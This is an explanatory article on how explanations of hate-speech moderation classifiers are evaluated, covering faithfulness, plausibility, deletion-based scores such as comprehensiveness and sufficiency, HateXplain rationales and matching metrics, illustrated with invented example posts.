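# Judging explanations of automated content moderation: trustworthiness metrics and their relation to user trust

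## What moderation explanations are, and what makes one trustworthy

Content moderation is deciding which posts may stay on an online platform and which must come down. Nobody can read everything users post, so platforms leave much of the sorting to classifiers, which are models that assign a post to a category such as hateful or not hateful, usually with a probability. According to *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small language model for labelling content, frontline reviewers and machine-learning models make the vast majority of decisions on any large platform, and the reviewers mostly must apply the written rules rather than use their own discretion.

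Platforms increasingly attach an explanation to a classifier's decision, such as a few highlighted words, a sentence of justification or a reference to a rule. Researchers have developed metrics for judging these explanations, and have also run experiments to measure whether people trust them and act sensibly on them. Explanations that score well on the metrics don't necessarily do well in the experiments.

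### What a classifier returns

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a developer guide, describes a free service that classifies text and images. For each input, the service returns one overall flag, a yes or no for each of thirteen categories (including hate, harassment and violence), and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In the guide's example, a still from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence and less than one in a million for hate. The guide advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. That seems wise given the error rates. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.790 for hate and 0.950 for sexual content on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

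The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A classifier receives the post "Those people are vermin, send them home" and gives it a hate score of 0.92. An explanation method then highlights the words "people", "vermin", "send" and "them".

The score of 0.92 reflects how similar the post is to posts that people labelled hateful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which developers collect thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, and the classifier learns to separate the violations from the rest. The policy itself is not an input to the classifier, so the score does not show that the post breaks any particular rule.

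gpt-oss-safeguard, the model that OpenAI released with that announcement, works differently. It takes a written policy and a post together, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. This has not made the older kind obsolete. OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and they are also faster and cheaper. Individual tools do come and go, though: Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective, a widely used scorer of toxic comments.

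### Highlights, written explanations and notices

A highlight marks the words that, according to some explanation method, drove the decision. Four families of method produce most of them.

Attention weights are numbers inside many neural networks that set how much each word counts when the network combines the words of a text. Obtaining them takes no extra computation, so researchers long read them as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. In one negative film review, the model gave the most weight to "waste", but when they constructed different weights that emphasized "was", the prediction stayed the same. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached the milder conclusion that attention is only a noisy predictor of a word's importance. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) records a reply by Wiegreffe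 and Pinter, who held that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation in every case. The debate mostly concerned small recurrent networks, so its measurements are of little use for judging current models, but attention highlights should no longer be trusted without further evidence.

Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change if the numerical representation of each word changed slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how these methods can miss an important word. If "vermin" has already pushed the score to a plateau, a slight change to its representation has no effect, so the plain gradient is zero and the word appears unimportant. The paper's remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual post.

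LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) treats the classifier as a black box. It deletes random words from the text, records the classifier's score for each altered copy, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the classifier's scores for texts close to the original. It then highlights the words with the largest weights.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, add the words one at a time, measure how much each one changes the expected score, and average each word's changes over all possible orders. A long post has far too many orders to compute, so practical versions approximate the average. The words' averages plus a starting value equal the score, which is 0.92 in the invented case.

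Written explanations justify a decision in ordinary sentences, usually composed by a language model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* shows how a developer can request the same decision as just a 0 or 1, with a rule identifier, or with a short rationale. Its sample rationale would fit the vermin post: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing." A sentence like this is easier to understand than four highlighted words, but it can also more easily be wrong without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given.

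Notices cite a rule, for instance "removed under our policy on hateful conduct". EU law requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they restrict content, so many people will first see an explanation in this form. A notice doesn't show which words raised the score. Where a traditional classifier made the decision, the platform added the rule afterwards by matching a category to a line in its rulebook.

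### Who reads them

A moderator, who reviews posts and decides what happens to them, needs quick help catching errors. For the vermin post, highlighting "vermin" directs the moderator to the word that decides the case, which depends on whether it refers to people or rats. An explanation that looks equally good for right and wrong decisions doesn't help the moderator tell them apart.

The user who wrote the post has to decide whether to appeal. The rule and the offending passage would help with that decision because they show what there is to contest, while a score of 0.92 would help little. Practitioners interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) thought accountability to users was essential to trust because they considered fully accurate moderation impossible at scale. One of them said that work on how well moderation functions often has little to do with work on how people perceive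 it. This applies to explanations too, since a platform could improve how well they function while neglecting how users perceive them, or the reverse.

Developers and auditors care less about any single post than about whether the classifier relies on wrong cues across thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the standard example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. Some moderation classifiers have a similar fault and treat a post as toxic because it mentions a group that others often attack. An explanation method that replaced the wrong cues with more sensible-looking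 words would hide this fault from auditors.

### Three separate questions

Is the decision right? Is the explanation true of the classifier? And does the reader, having seen the explanation, trust the decision? People often run these together, so consider a moderator with three posts in the queue, all of which the classifier has scored as hateful. (The posts are as fictitious as the numbers above.)

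The moderator first sees the vermin post. Suppose the classifier correctly flagged it because of the phrase "send them home", but a faulty explanation method highlights "are" instead. The moderator finds this absurd, distrusts the explanation, begins to doubt the decision too, and passes the post to a colleague.

The next example is a pest-control firm's advertisement that reads "Rats are vermin, send them packing". The classifier flags it because of the word "vermin", and the explanation highlights that word. The moderator sees the mistake and clears the post. The explanation accurately shows what the classifier reacted to, but the classifier's decision is wrong, and the moderator is right not to trust that decision.

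The last post, "He called my neighbours vermin and told them to go home", is a complaint. The classifier again reacted to the one word, but the moderator reads a fluent written explanation that the author demands the expulsion of an ethnic group. The moderator believes it and deletes the post, so of the three, only trust is present.

Real classifiers produce similar mismatches. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. They had annotators label each post as hateful, offensive or normal and mark the words behind each hateful or offensive label. Several classifiers correctly labelled one antisemitic post as hateful, but LIME gave different words for different classifiers. BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, picked out several of the annotators' words but wrongly labelled the post offensive.

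### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Accuracy tests check whether moderation decisions are right, but judging the explanations requires other criteria. Three such criteria recur throughout the literature.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the classifier's decision. The highlight "people, vermin, send, them" is faithful to the extent that those four words raised the score to 0.92. Some papers call this fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues require only *local* fidelity, meaning that the explanation must match the classifier's behaviour on texts similar to the one being explained, but may fail to match it on others.

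Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers often measure it by how closely the explanation matches human rationales, the words that annotators mark as their reason for a label. In Mathew and colleagues' dataset, annotators marked an average of between five and six words in each hateful post. The average length of all posts in the dataset was about 23 words.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the post is edited in a way that should not matter, or when the method is rerun or given a different random seed. Adding an exclamation mark to the vermin post should not move the highlight from "vermin" to "home" if the score stays at 0.92. Running the same method twice should not move it either, but with LIME it could, because LIME's deletions are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists that sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's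 results. Stability alone proves little, because a method that always highlighted the longest word in a post would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the classifier.

People can judge plausibility at a glance, but it is not a reliable guide to faithfulness. An odd highlight may mean that the classifier uses odd cues or that the explanation method has failed, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably tell these apart. A more faithful explanation can even be less plausible. *CAuSE* (2025), which presents a system for writing explanations of classifiers' decisions, reports that explanations more faithful to the classifier can score lower when compared with human-written ones, since the classifier may not decide as a person would.

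### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's attitude towards a system, trustworthiness as the property of the system that justifies this attitude, and reliance as a decision or action that takes the system's output into account. In moderation, that decision is whether to follow the classifier or override it. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, as with the complaint about the neighbour.

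*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) points out that people can rely on a system with little or no trust in it. A moderator who has only seconds per post, or is told to accept every score above 0.9, may follow a classifier they think is poor. Agreement rates are therefore weak evidence of trust, and favourable questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how that moderator will handle the next post.

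*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adds the condition that trust is warranted only if trustworthiness causes it. By this definition, a moderator who trusts an excellent classifier only because its explanations read smoothly has unwarranted trust, even if no mistake ever follows. Philosophers also dispute whether "trust" is the right word for machines at all. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that some equate trust with reliance, while others reserve it for relations between beings who can recognise one another morally. The dispute matters less for measurement, because an experimenter can record the attitude and the behaviour separately, whichever side is right.

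### Convincing but false

The best-known argument for keeping faithfulness and plausibility apart comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. Legal consequences depend on that belief. A plausible but unfaithful explanation, they write, "may be the worst-case scenario".

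An unfaithful explanation is worse when it is plausible, perhaps because the error is then harder to catch. In the moderator's queue, the absurd highlight on "are" at least put the moderator on guard, whereas the fluent sentence about expulsion removed the last chance of noticing the mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg support the claim with reasoning rather than an experiment, in an opinion piece. They also complicate it by describing a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights are unfaithful by design, but they would still help users, because the nice-looking ones coincide with correct decisions. An unfaithful explanation is therefore not always harmful. It becomes dangerous when it looks equally convincing whether the decision is right or wrong, and text from language models seems especially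 prone to this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such models often give responses that are highly plausible but not necessarily faithful.

The punctuation case also shows that better performance by users is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from faithfulness tests altogether, arguing that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The distinction is still used in other fields, for example in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026).

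They also urge researchers to measure how faithful a method is rather than whether it is faithful, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. The degree of faithfulness measured also depends on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning by language models, all from cases where a planted hint had influenced the answer. The overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed with the scoring method.

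## Testing whether an explanation reflects the classifier's decision

If the word "vermin" drove a classifier's decision, deleting it should lower the score. Most automatic tests of faithfulness rest on this idea. The tester edits the post, runs the classifier again and records what changes, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation looks sensible.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) set out the standard version in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. The datasets cover tasks such as film reviews, medical trials and fact-checking, but not hate speech. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their two scores were the best possible, and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question. Hate speech researchers have used the scores ever since.

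### Deleting the highlight, then keeping only the highlight

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose how many words a highlight may contain. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. Mathew and colleagues did the same for HateXplain and arrived at five words.
2. Delete the highlighted words from the post and run the classifier on what remains.
3. Go back to the full post, keep only the highlighted words, and run the classifier on those.
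4. Record the probabilities for the full post and for both reduced versions. All three must refer to the class that the classifier chose for the full post, even if a reduced version would receive a different label.
5. Calculate the two scores below for each post and average them over many posts.
6. Repeat everything with random highlights of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random runs.

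Let x be the post, r the highlight, and m(x)ⱼ the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen class j. The two scores are:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the classifier lost confidence when the highlighted words were removed. Sufficiency should be low, which means the classifier produced nearly the original score from the highlighted words alone, though the name leads many readers to expect that higher is better.

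Deleting the highlighted words "people", "vermin", "send" and "them" from the invented vermin post leaves "Those are home". The table compares this highlight with one random highlight of four words.

| Highlight | Full post | Highlight deleted | Only highlight kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people, vermin, send, them | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| those, are, them, home (random) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

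The second row helps interpret the 0.57, because deleting any four of the seven words might change the classifier's score a lot. Deleting the randomly highlighted words changes it far less, so the explanation method seems to have found words that matter to the classifier. However, this random highlight happens to miss "vermin". Four words drawn at random from seven will include any given word 57% of the time, so a single draw is poor evidence on a short post, and averaging over many draws would probably show a smaller gap between the explanation and a random highlight.

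The choice of posts in step 5 also affects the comprehensiveness score. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) explains only the decisions that flag a post, because it is difficult to say why "I would like some coffee" is *not* hate speech. Deleting words from a harmless post usually leaves another harmless post, so an average that includes many of them will tend to show low comprehensiveness for every method.

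Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that deleting the highlighted words made the classifier more confident, which is odd if those words were the reason for its decision. Negative sufficiency is more common, and means that the highlighted words alone scored higher than the whole post, so the rest of the post was lowering the score. For example, if the classifier gives the complaint "He called my neighbours vermin and told them to go home" a score of 0.70, but gives "vermin go home" 0.90, sufficiency is −0.20.

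The highlight omits "He called", which counted against the hateful label and which a moderator needs to see, yet its score of −0.20 would count as excellent because lower is better. Values slightly below zero are not a concern, but a large negative value suggests that the highlight shows only one side of the classifier's evidence.

### Labels, weights and replacement words

Some classifiers return a label without a probability. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard can answer with just 0 or 1. A tester can then measure label agreement, the share of posts that keep their label when the classifier receives only the highlight. The reverse check measures how often the label changes when the highlight is removed. With a cut-off of 0.5, the vermin post passes both checks, because the highlight alone is still labelled hateful at 0.88 and the rest of the post drops to 0.35.

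Label agreement also suits a platform that removes everything above a fixed threshold, because users are affected only when a score crosses it. The measure is coarse, though. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it registers a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 but not one from 0.92 to 0.51. Serrano and Smith used a somewhat finer variant, counting how many words they had to delete, starting with the most important, before the label changed.

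Another criticism of the standard test is that it discards information. LIME might give "vermin" a weight of 0.60 and "them" a weight of 0.05, but the test treats both words alike once they are in the highlight. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft versions of both scores. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) explains that the soft test perturbs each word in proportion to its importance, whereas the hard test keeps or deletes the whole word. It also notes that the soft scores have proved more robust than the hard ones.

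Soft scores work well for comparing methods that assign a weight to every word, especially when any choice of highlight length would be arbitrary. They cannot be used to test a list of words without weights, such as the four that a moderator sees on screen. Because a word cannot be partly deleted from a text, soft scores also require access to the inside of the classifier, which customers of commercial moderation services rarely have.

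Balkır and colleagues started from a problem specific to hate speech. In "I hate women", the word "women" ought to matter, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. Yet the word should not be enough to get a post flagged. A single importance score cannot express both facts, so they gave each word two scores:

- Necessity is the probability that a flagged post stops being flagged when something else replaces the word.
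- Sufficiency is the probability that a post is flagged when the word stays and other words change.

Here, a high sufficiency score means that the word alone can trigger the classifier, whereas in *ERASER* a lower score means greater sufficiency. The score here also applies to a single word rather than a highlighted passage.

To estimate necessity, the method blanks out random groups of words that include "women", and a language model fills the gaps with one to seven new tokens (words or parts of words). The classifier labels each new sentence, and the method calculates how often the label changed. Sentences with fewer replacements get more weight because a label change is easier to attribute to "women". For sufficiency, the groups always exclude "women", and sentences that keep less of the original get more weight.

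Balkır and colleagues trained the gap-filling model only on harmless posts. A model trained on all posts might fill the gaps around "women" with hateful text. The classifier would then correctly flag the new sentence, but the explanation would wrongly attribute the flag to the word "women".

They tried the method on six BERT classifiers, using sentences openly hateful towards women or Muslims, then checked how the same classifiers handled harmless sentences. For one classifier, trained on hate labels from a 2018 Twitter dataset, sufficiency was 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims". It wrongly flagged 2% of neutral or friendly sentences about women, but 78% of those about Muslims. Low necessity revealed a different fault. The classifier with the lowest necessity for both words, trained on the same dataset's broader abuse labels, flagged 37% of abuse aimed at objects, a category that includes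 "I really can't stand cauliflower".

Ordinary importance scores did not always reflect how often a classifier wrongly flagged harmless mentions of a word. SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same average importance in two abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although the first wrongly flagged 78% of harmless mentions and the second 22%. LIME gave the word an average importance of about zero in a classifier that also wrongly flagged 78%.

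This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a good comprehensiveness score would be, because scores calculated on hateful sentences predicted errors on a different kind of sentence. But it comes from six classifiers, two groups and English sentences built from templates. The method needs roughly a hundred altered copies for each word, so it seems better suited to auditing a classifier for suspected bias against particular groups than to explaining every post in a moderation queue.

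### Posts that nobody would write

People don't post "Those are home". The score may fall to 0.35 because the hateful words are gone, or because the classifier gives a more or less arbitrary score to a fragment unlike anything in its training data.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with an extreme case, in which BERT is trained to classify single words as positive or negative and its decisions are explained by replacing each word with BERT's special blank symbol. Every explanation then depends on the score for the blank symbol, which never occurred in the training data. That score comes largely from the random numbers with which training began, so two equally accurate classifiers could receive different explanations just because they started from different random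 numbers.

Hase and colleagues argue that when a tester removes words from a post and a given trained classifier's score falls, the removal clearly caused the fall. They therefore reject the common form of the objection, that nobody can tell whether the missing words or the strange input was responsible. In their view, the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data, but on strange inputs it partly reflects accidents of training. Both versions of the objection lead to much the same practical advice, which is to make the reduced posts less strange to the classifier.

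One option is to choose a gentler way of removing words. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- deleting the words outright
- replacing them with the blank symbol
- setting their numerical representations to zero
- telling the network to ignore their positions
- averaging over likely replacements from a language model

One study compared ways of removing random words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) by measuring the accuracy that remained. Replacing the words with a blank symbol and making the model ignore their positions preserved the most accuracy. Setting the words' representations to zero gave accuracy up to about 10 points lower than the blank symbol, and averaging over likely replacements was regularly more than 10 points below the best method.

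The last result is in tension with Balkır and colleagues' use of generated text. Replacement words make sentences more natural, but they can also add evidence for the wrong class, which would lower accuracy too, so accuracy after random removal may be an unfair test of replacement. The two papers also used different language models to fill the gaps, and the comparison of the five methods included no hate speech data, so which method to use for moderation remains an open question.

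The more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on reduced texts as well. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. Average accuracy on six datasets fell by only 0.7 points, while accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

Explanation scores often got worse after this training. When the researchers picked the best of many random highlights for each text, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset they reported, by up to 24 points. Some of the high comprehensiveness in the literature probably arises because strange inputs can push a classifier's confidence to either extreme. The training produces a new classifier, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain the decisions of the one already in use.

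In the same experiments, picking the best of many random highlights beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, with the same computing budget for both. Random search optimised sufficiency directly, so this result does not make LIME useless, but it shows that a method can easily score well on sufficiency by searching for it. A tester should therefore ask how a method found its highlights before relying on its sufficiency score.

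### Posts with more than one insult

Another invented post, "Those people are vermin, parasites and scum", scores 0.96, and an explanation highlights only "vermin". Deleting that word leaves two other insults, and the score falls only to 0.94. Keeping only "vermin" gives 0.93. The explanation therefore has good sufficiency (0.03) but poor comprehensiveness (0.02), even though "vermin" was one of the classifier's reasons.

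Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, had students mark the personal attacks in 1,089 Wikipedia comments. Of the comments with at least one attack, 29% had more than one. Carton and colleagues argue that a minimal highlight is a poor guide for moderators because it shows them only part of what is objectionable. It can also mislead the commenter by implying that the other insults were acceptable.

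Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean that the highlight is irrelevant or that it is incomplete. Sufficiency helps tell these apart, since an irrelevant highlight would usually score badly on both measures. A tester can also lengthen the highlight and see whether the probability eventually drops sharply.

Carton and colleagues built their remedy into the classifier. One network selects words from a comment, and a second judges the comment from those words alone. They added a third network, which tries to detect an attack from the remaining words, and trained the first to leave no words that would help it do so. Many gaps in the remaining text would also have revealed an attack, so they swapped the pattern of gaps between comments for half of each training batch.

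With the third network, the highlights captured 58% of the words that people had marked, up from 49%, with no loss of accuracy in detecting attacks. The gain was modest, partly because the system already highlighted more than it needed to without the third network. Like retraining on fragments, this method only works for someone who can build the classifier from scratch.

### Highlight length, and comparing one classifier with another

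Longer highlights get better scores. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that as the share of highlighted words grows, comprehensiveness naturally rises and sufficiency, where lower is better, falls. A highlight that covers the entire post has perfect sufficiency but doesn't show which words mattered. A method that highlights ten words should not rank above one that highlights five just because it was allowed more words.

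Comparisons between datasets have the same problem when each dataset has its own highlight length, as *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out. The usual remedy, which also comes from DeYoung and colleagues, is to average the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. This works well for long documents but not for short posts. Posts in HateXplain average 23 words, so 1% is less than a quarter of a word and 5% is about one word. For posts it seems more sensible to report results for one, three, five and ten words separately, and to give most attention to the length that moderators will see.

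Comprehensiveness is harder to compare between classifiers because they can give different scores to an empty text. Suppose two classifiers both give the vermin post 0.92 with a comprehensiveness of 0.57, but the first gives an empty text 0.30 and the second gives it 0.05. Deleting every word would lower the first classifier's score by 0.62 and the second's by 0.87. The highlight therefore accounts for 92% of the possible fall for the first classifier but only 66% for the second. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) uses this ratio as normalised comprehensiveness.

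Zhao and Aletras give the matching formula for sufficiency. They reverse the score, so that S = 1 − max(0, sufficiency), and then calculate (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀), where S₀ is the value of S for an empty text. For the first classifier, S is 0.96 and S₀ is 0.38, which gives 0.94. A higher score is now better, and papers do not always remind readers of this reversal. The formula also treats every negative sufficiency as zero, so the complaint with −0.20 would get a perfect score, which would hide the warning sign.

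Details like these are worth checking before comparing published figures. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* has 1 − S in the denominator where Zhao and Aletras have 1 − S₀. With the numbers above, that would give 14.5 instead of 0.94, so it is probably a misprint.

Normalisation also has a weakness, because it relies on the classifier's score for an empty text, which is a very unnatural input. Carton and colleagues found that their network gave an empty comment a score of about 0.5 by default, and that setting this score to 0.05 by hand made the highlights match human ones more closely. The score for an empty text may therefore reflect a technical default more than anything the classifier learned about hate speech.

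Dividing by the score for random highlights avoids using the empty text. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* does this for both hard and soft scores, so a ratio above 1 is better than chance. In the vermin example, the ratio for comprehensiveness would be 0.57 / 0.08, or about 7. The ratio becomes unstable when the random score is close to zero, so it is safer to report both scores alongside it.

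### How common methods score on hate speech

DeYoung and colleagues tested explanations of a BERT-based classifier on film reviews and found a comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for simple gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random highlights. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On a dataset of sentence pairs, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583 against 0.487 for random highlights, so the words with the most attention were worse at reproducing the decision than random words.

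The main early figures for hate speech come from Mathew and colleagues (2020), who tested five-word highlights on HateXplain. The CNN-GRU and BiRNN classifiers in the table are smaller and older kinds of network than BERT.

| Classifier | Highlight method | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU | LIME | 0.627 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
| BiRNN | LIME | 0.595 | 0.421 | −0.051 |
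| BiRNN with attention | Attention | 0.621 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiRNN with attention | LIME | 0.621 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.690 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.690 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT trained with human rationales | Attention | 0.698 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT trained with human rationales | LIME | 0.698 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Mathew and colleagues concluded that LIME seems more faithful than attention, and the table mostly supports them. Where both methods explain the same classifier, LIME always has lower sufficiency and usually has higher comprehensiveness. On plain BERT, attention has higher comprehensiveness, but the gap of 0.011 is too small to support a conclusion.

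Training BERT to attend to the words that people had marked worsened the sufficiency score of its attention highlights from 0.057 to 0.160 (lower is better). Training attention on marked words evidently does not guarantee that the classifier's decision will depend on them.

Comparisons between rows of the table are riskier. BERT's higher comprehensiveness may mean that its highlights are more faithful, or that it is more sensitive to missing words. A row for random highlights would have helped to settle this, but the table has none. Mathew and colleagues also name CNN-GRU as the best classifier on sufficiency because it has the lowest value, −0.082. By the argument above, that value may equally mean that LIME's five words left out context that counted against the label.

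In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on HateXplain with human rationales in various forms and used its attention as the explanation. Across the ten configurations they list for this dataset, including the 2020 system, comprehensiveness ranges from 0.260 to 0.479 and sufficiency from −0.033 to 0.293. The best comprehensiveness is only slightly above the 0.447 that plain BERT reached in 2020.

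Muscato and colleagues also calculated soft scores, which rank the configurations very differently. The configuration with the worst hard sufficiency (0.293) has the best soft sufficiency (0.092), while the one with the best hard sufficiency (−0.033) has one of the worst soft values (0.334). Hard and soft scores evidently measure different things, so a developer who chose a classifier by one could get a classifier that does poorly on the other. Some of the differences may be noise, since they used a single random seed. They also used only BERT-sized classifiers, to allow comparison with earlier work, so the results may not hold for large language models that apply a written policy.

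Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients on a RoBERTa classifier for toxic comments. They trained the classifier on 20,000 comments from news sites, and it reached an accuracy of 0.94 on 4,000 test comments. SHAP tended to pick out a few explicit words, such as insults, while Integrated Gradients spread the importance over more of the comment. For one comment that the classifier labelled harmless with 99.7% confidence, Integrated Gradients ranked "war", "to" and "http" among the most important words.

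Dhara and Sheth deliberately relied on individual cases instead of automatic faithfulness scores. Their examples illustrate how the two methods differ but cannot show which one is closer to the classifier's actual behaviour. Deleting "to" and "http" and rerunning the classifier would be a quick way to check whether those words influenced its decision.

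## Comparing an explanation with the reasons people give

To check whether a highlight makes sense to people, which deletion tests do not show, the tester compares it with a human rationale. This comparison does not involve rerunning the classifier, so a good result means only that the highlight resembles the human rationale.

### How annotators marked the posts in HateXplain

HateXplain is one of the few English hate speech datasets with human rationales, according to *X-MuTeST* (2026), which adds new rationales in Hindi, Telugu and English. To build HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues searched for posts using a list of terms from earlier hate speech research, and removed reposts, duplicates and anything with a link, picture or video. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. In a trial round, 621 people labelled 20 posts each, and 253 went on to the main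 task.

Three annotators labelled each post, and the majority decided its label. The researchers excluded from their analysis 919 posts that all three had labelled differently, leaving 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. Two or three annotators then marked the words in each hateful or offensive post that could justify its label. The researchers tried to get these marks from the people who had labelled the post, but this wasn't always possible, so some annotators were justifying a label that someone else had chosen.

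The normal posts in HateXplain have no rationales, so when a classifier wrongly flags one, as it did with the pest-control advertisement, there is nothing to compare the highlighted words with. Plausibility scores on HateXplain therefore leave out false alarms, which are among the cases where a moderator most needs a revealing explanation.

The search terms probably shaped the rationales too. The three content words that annotators marked most often in hateful posts occur in 30% of those posts, and the top three for offensive posts occur in 47%. A method that highlighted slurs from a list would match many rationales, even if the classifier's output depended on other words.

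Rationales also exist for a few other languages, and *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists datasets in Vietnamese, Persian, Tamil-English and Brazilian Portuguese. The Portuguese one, HateBRXplain, has 7,000 Instagram comments, half of them offensive, from the accounts of Brazilian politicians. Muscato and colleagues mention two expert annotators for it, while *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) mentions three.

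### Three ways to score the match

Suppose the annotators' merged rationale for the vermin post is "vermin, send, home". The classifier's highlight is still "people, vermin, send, them".

**Overlap F1** starts from the intersection over union, which is the number of words in both lists divided by the number of words in either:

overlap = 2 / 5 = 0.40

A highlight counts as a match only if this figure is above 0.5, so there is no match here. The tester then calculates the share of highlights that match (precision) and the share of rationales that have a match (recall), and combines them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is low if either share is low.

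The threshold makes this score strict. Dropping "people" from the highlight raises the overlap to exactly 0.50, which still fails. A highlight fixed at five words can never match a rationale of one or two words, or one of ten or more, whichever words it contains.

**Token F1** applies the same formula to single words. Two of the four highlighted words are in the rationale, so precision is 0.50. Two of the three rationale words are in the highlight, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.57. Near misses now earn credit, but every word counts equally, so the highlight "people, send, them, home" also scores 0.57 even though it leaves out "vermin".

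**The area under the precision-recall curve**, or AUPRC, uses the weights behind the highlight. The tester lowers a cut-off so that the highlight grows one word at a time, and records precision and recall at each step. Suppose the method ranks the words "vermin, people, send, them, home, those, are". The rationale words appear at ranks one, three and five, where precision is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5. Their average, a common way to estimate the area, is 0.76. This score is less impressive than it looks, because a random order of these seven words would average 0.58. AUPRC also reflects little of what a moderator sees, because the screen shows a few words and not a ranking.

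None of the three gives credit for an equally good alternative. In "Those people are vermin, parasites and scum", a highlight on "scum" scores zero against a rationale of "vermin".

The same explanations can score very differently on different metrics. In Mathew and colleagues' results, the attention highlights of plain BERT have an overlap F1 of 0.130, a token F1 of 0.497 and an AUPRC of 0.778. Judged by overlap F1 alone, BERT's highlights would seem to have almost nothing in common with the annotators'.

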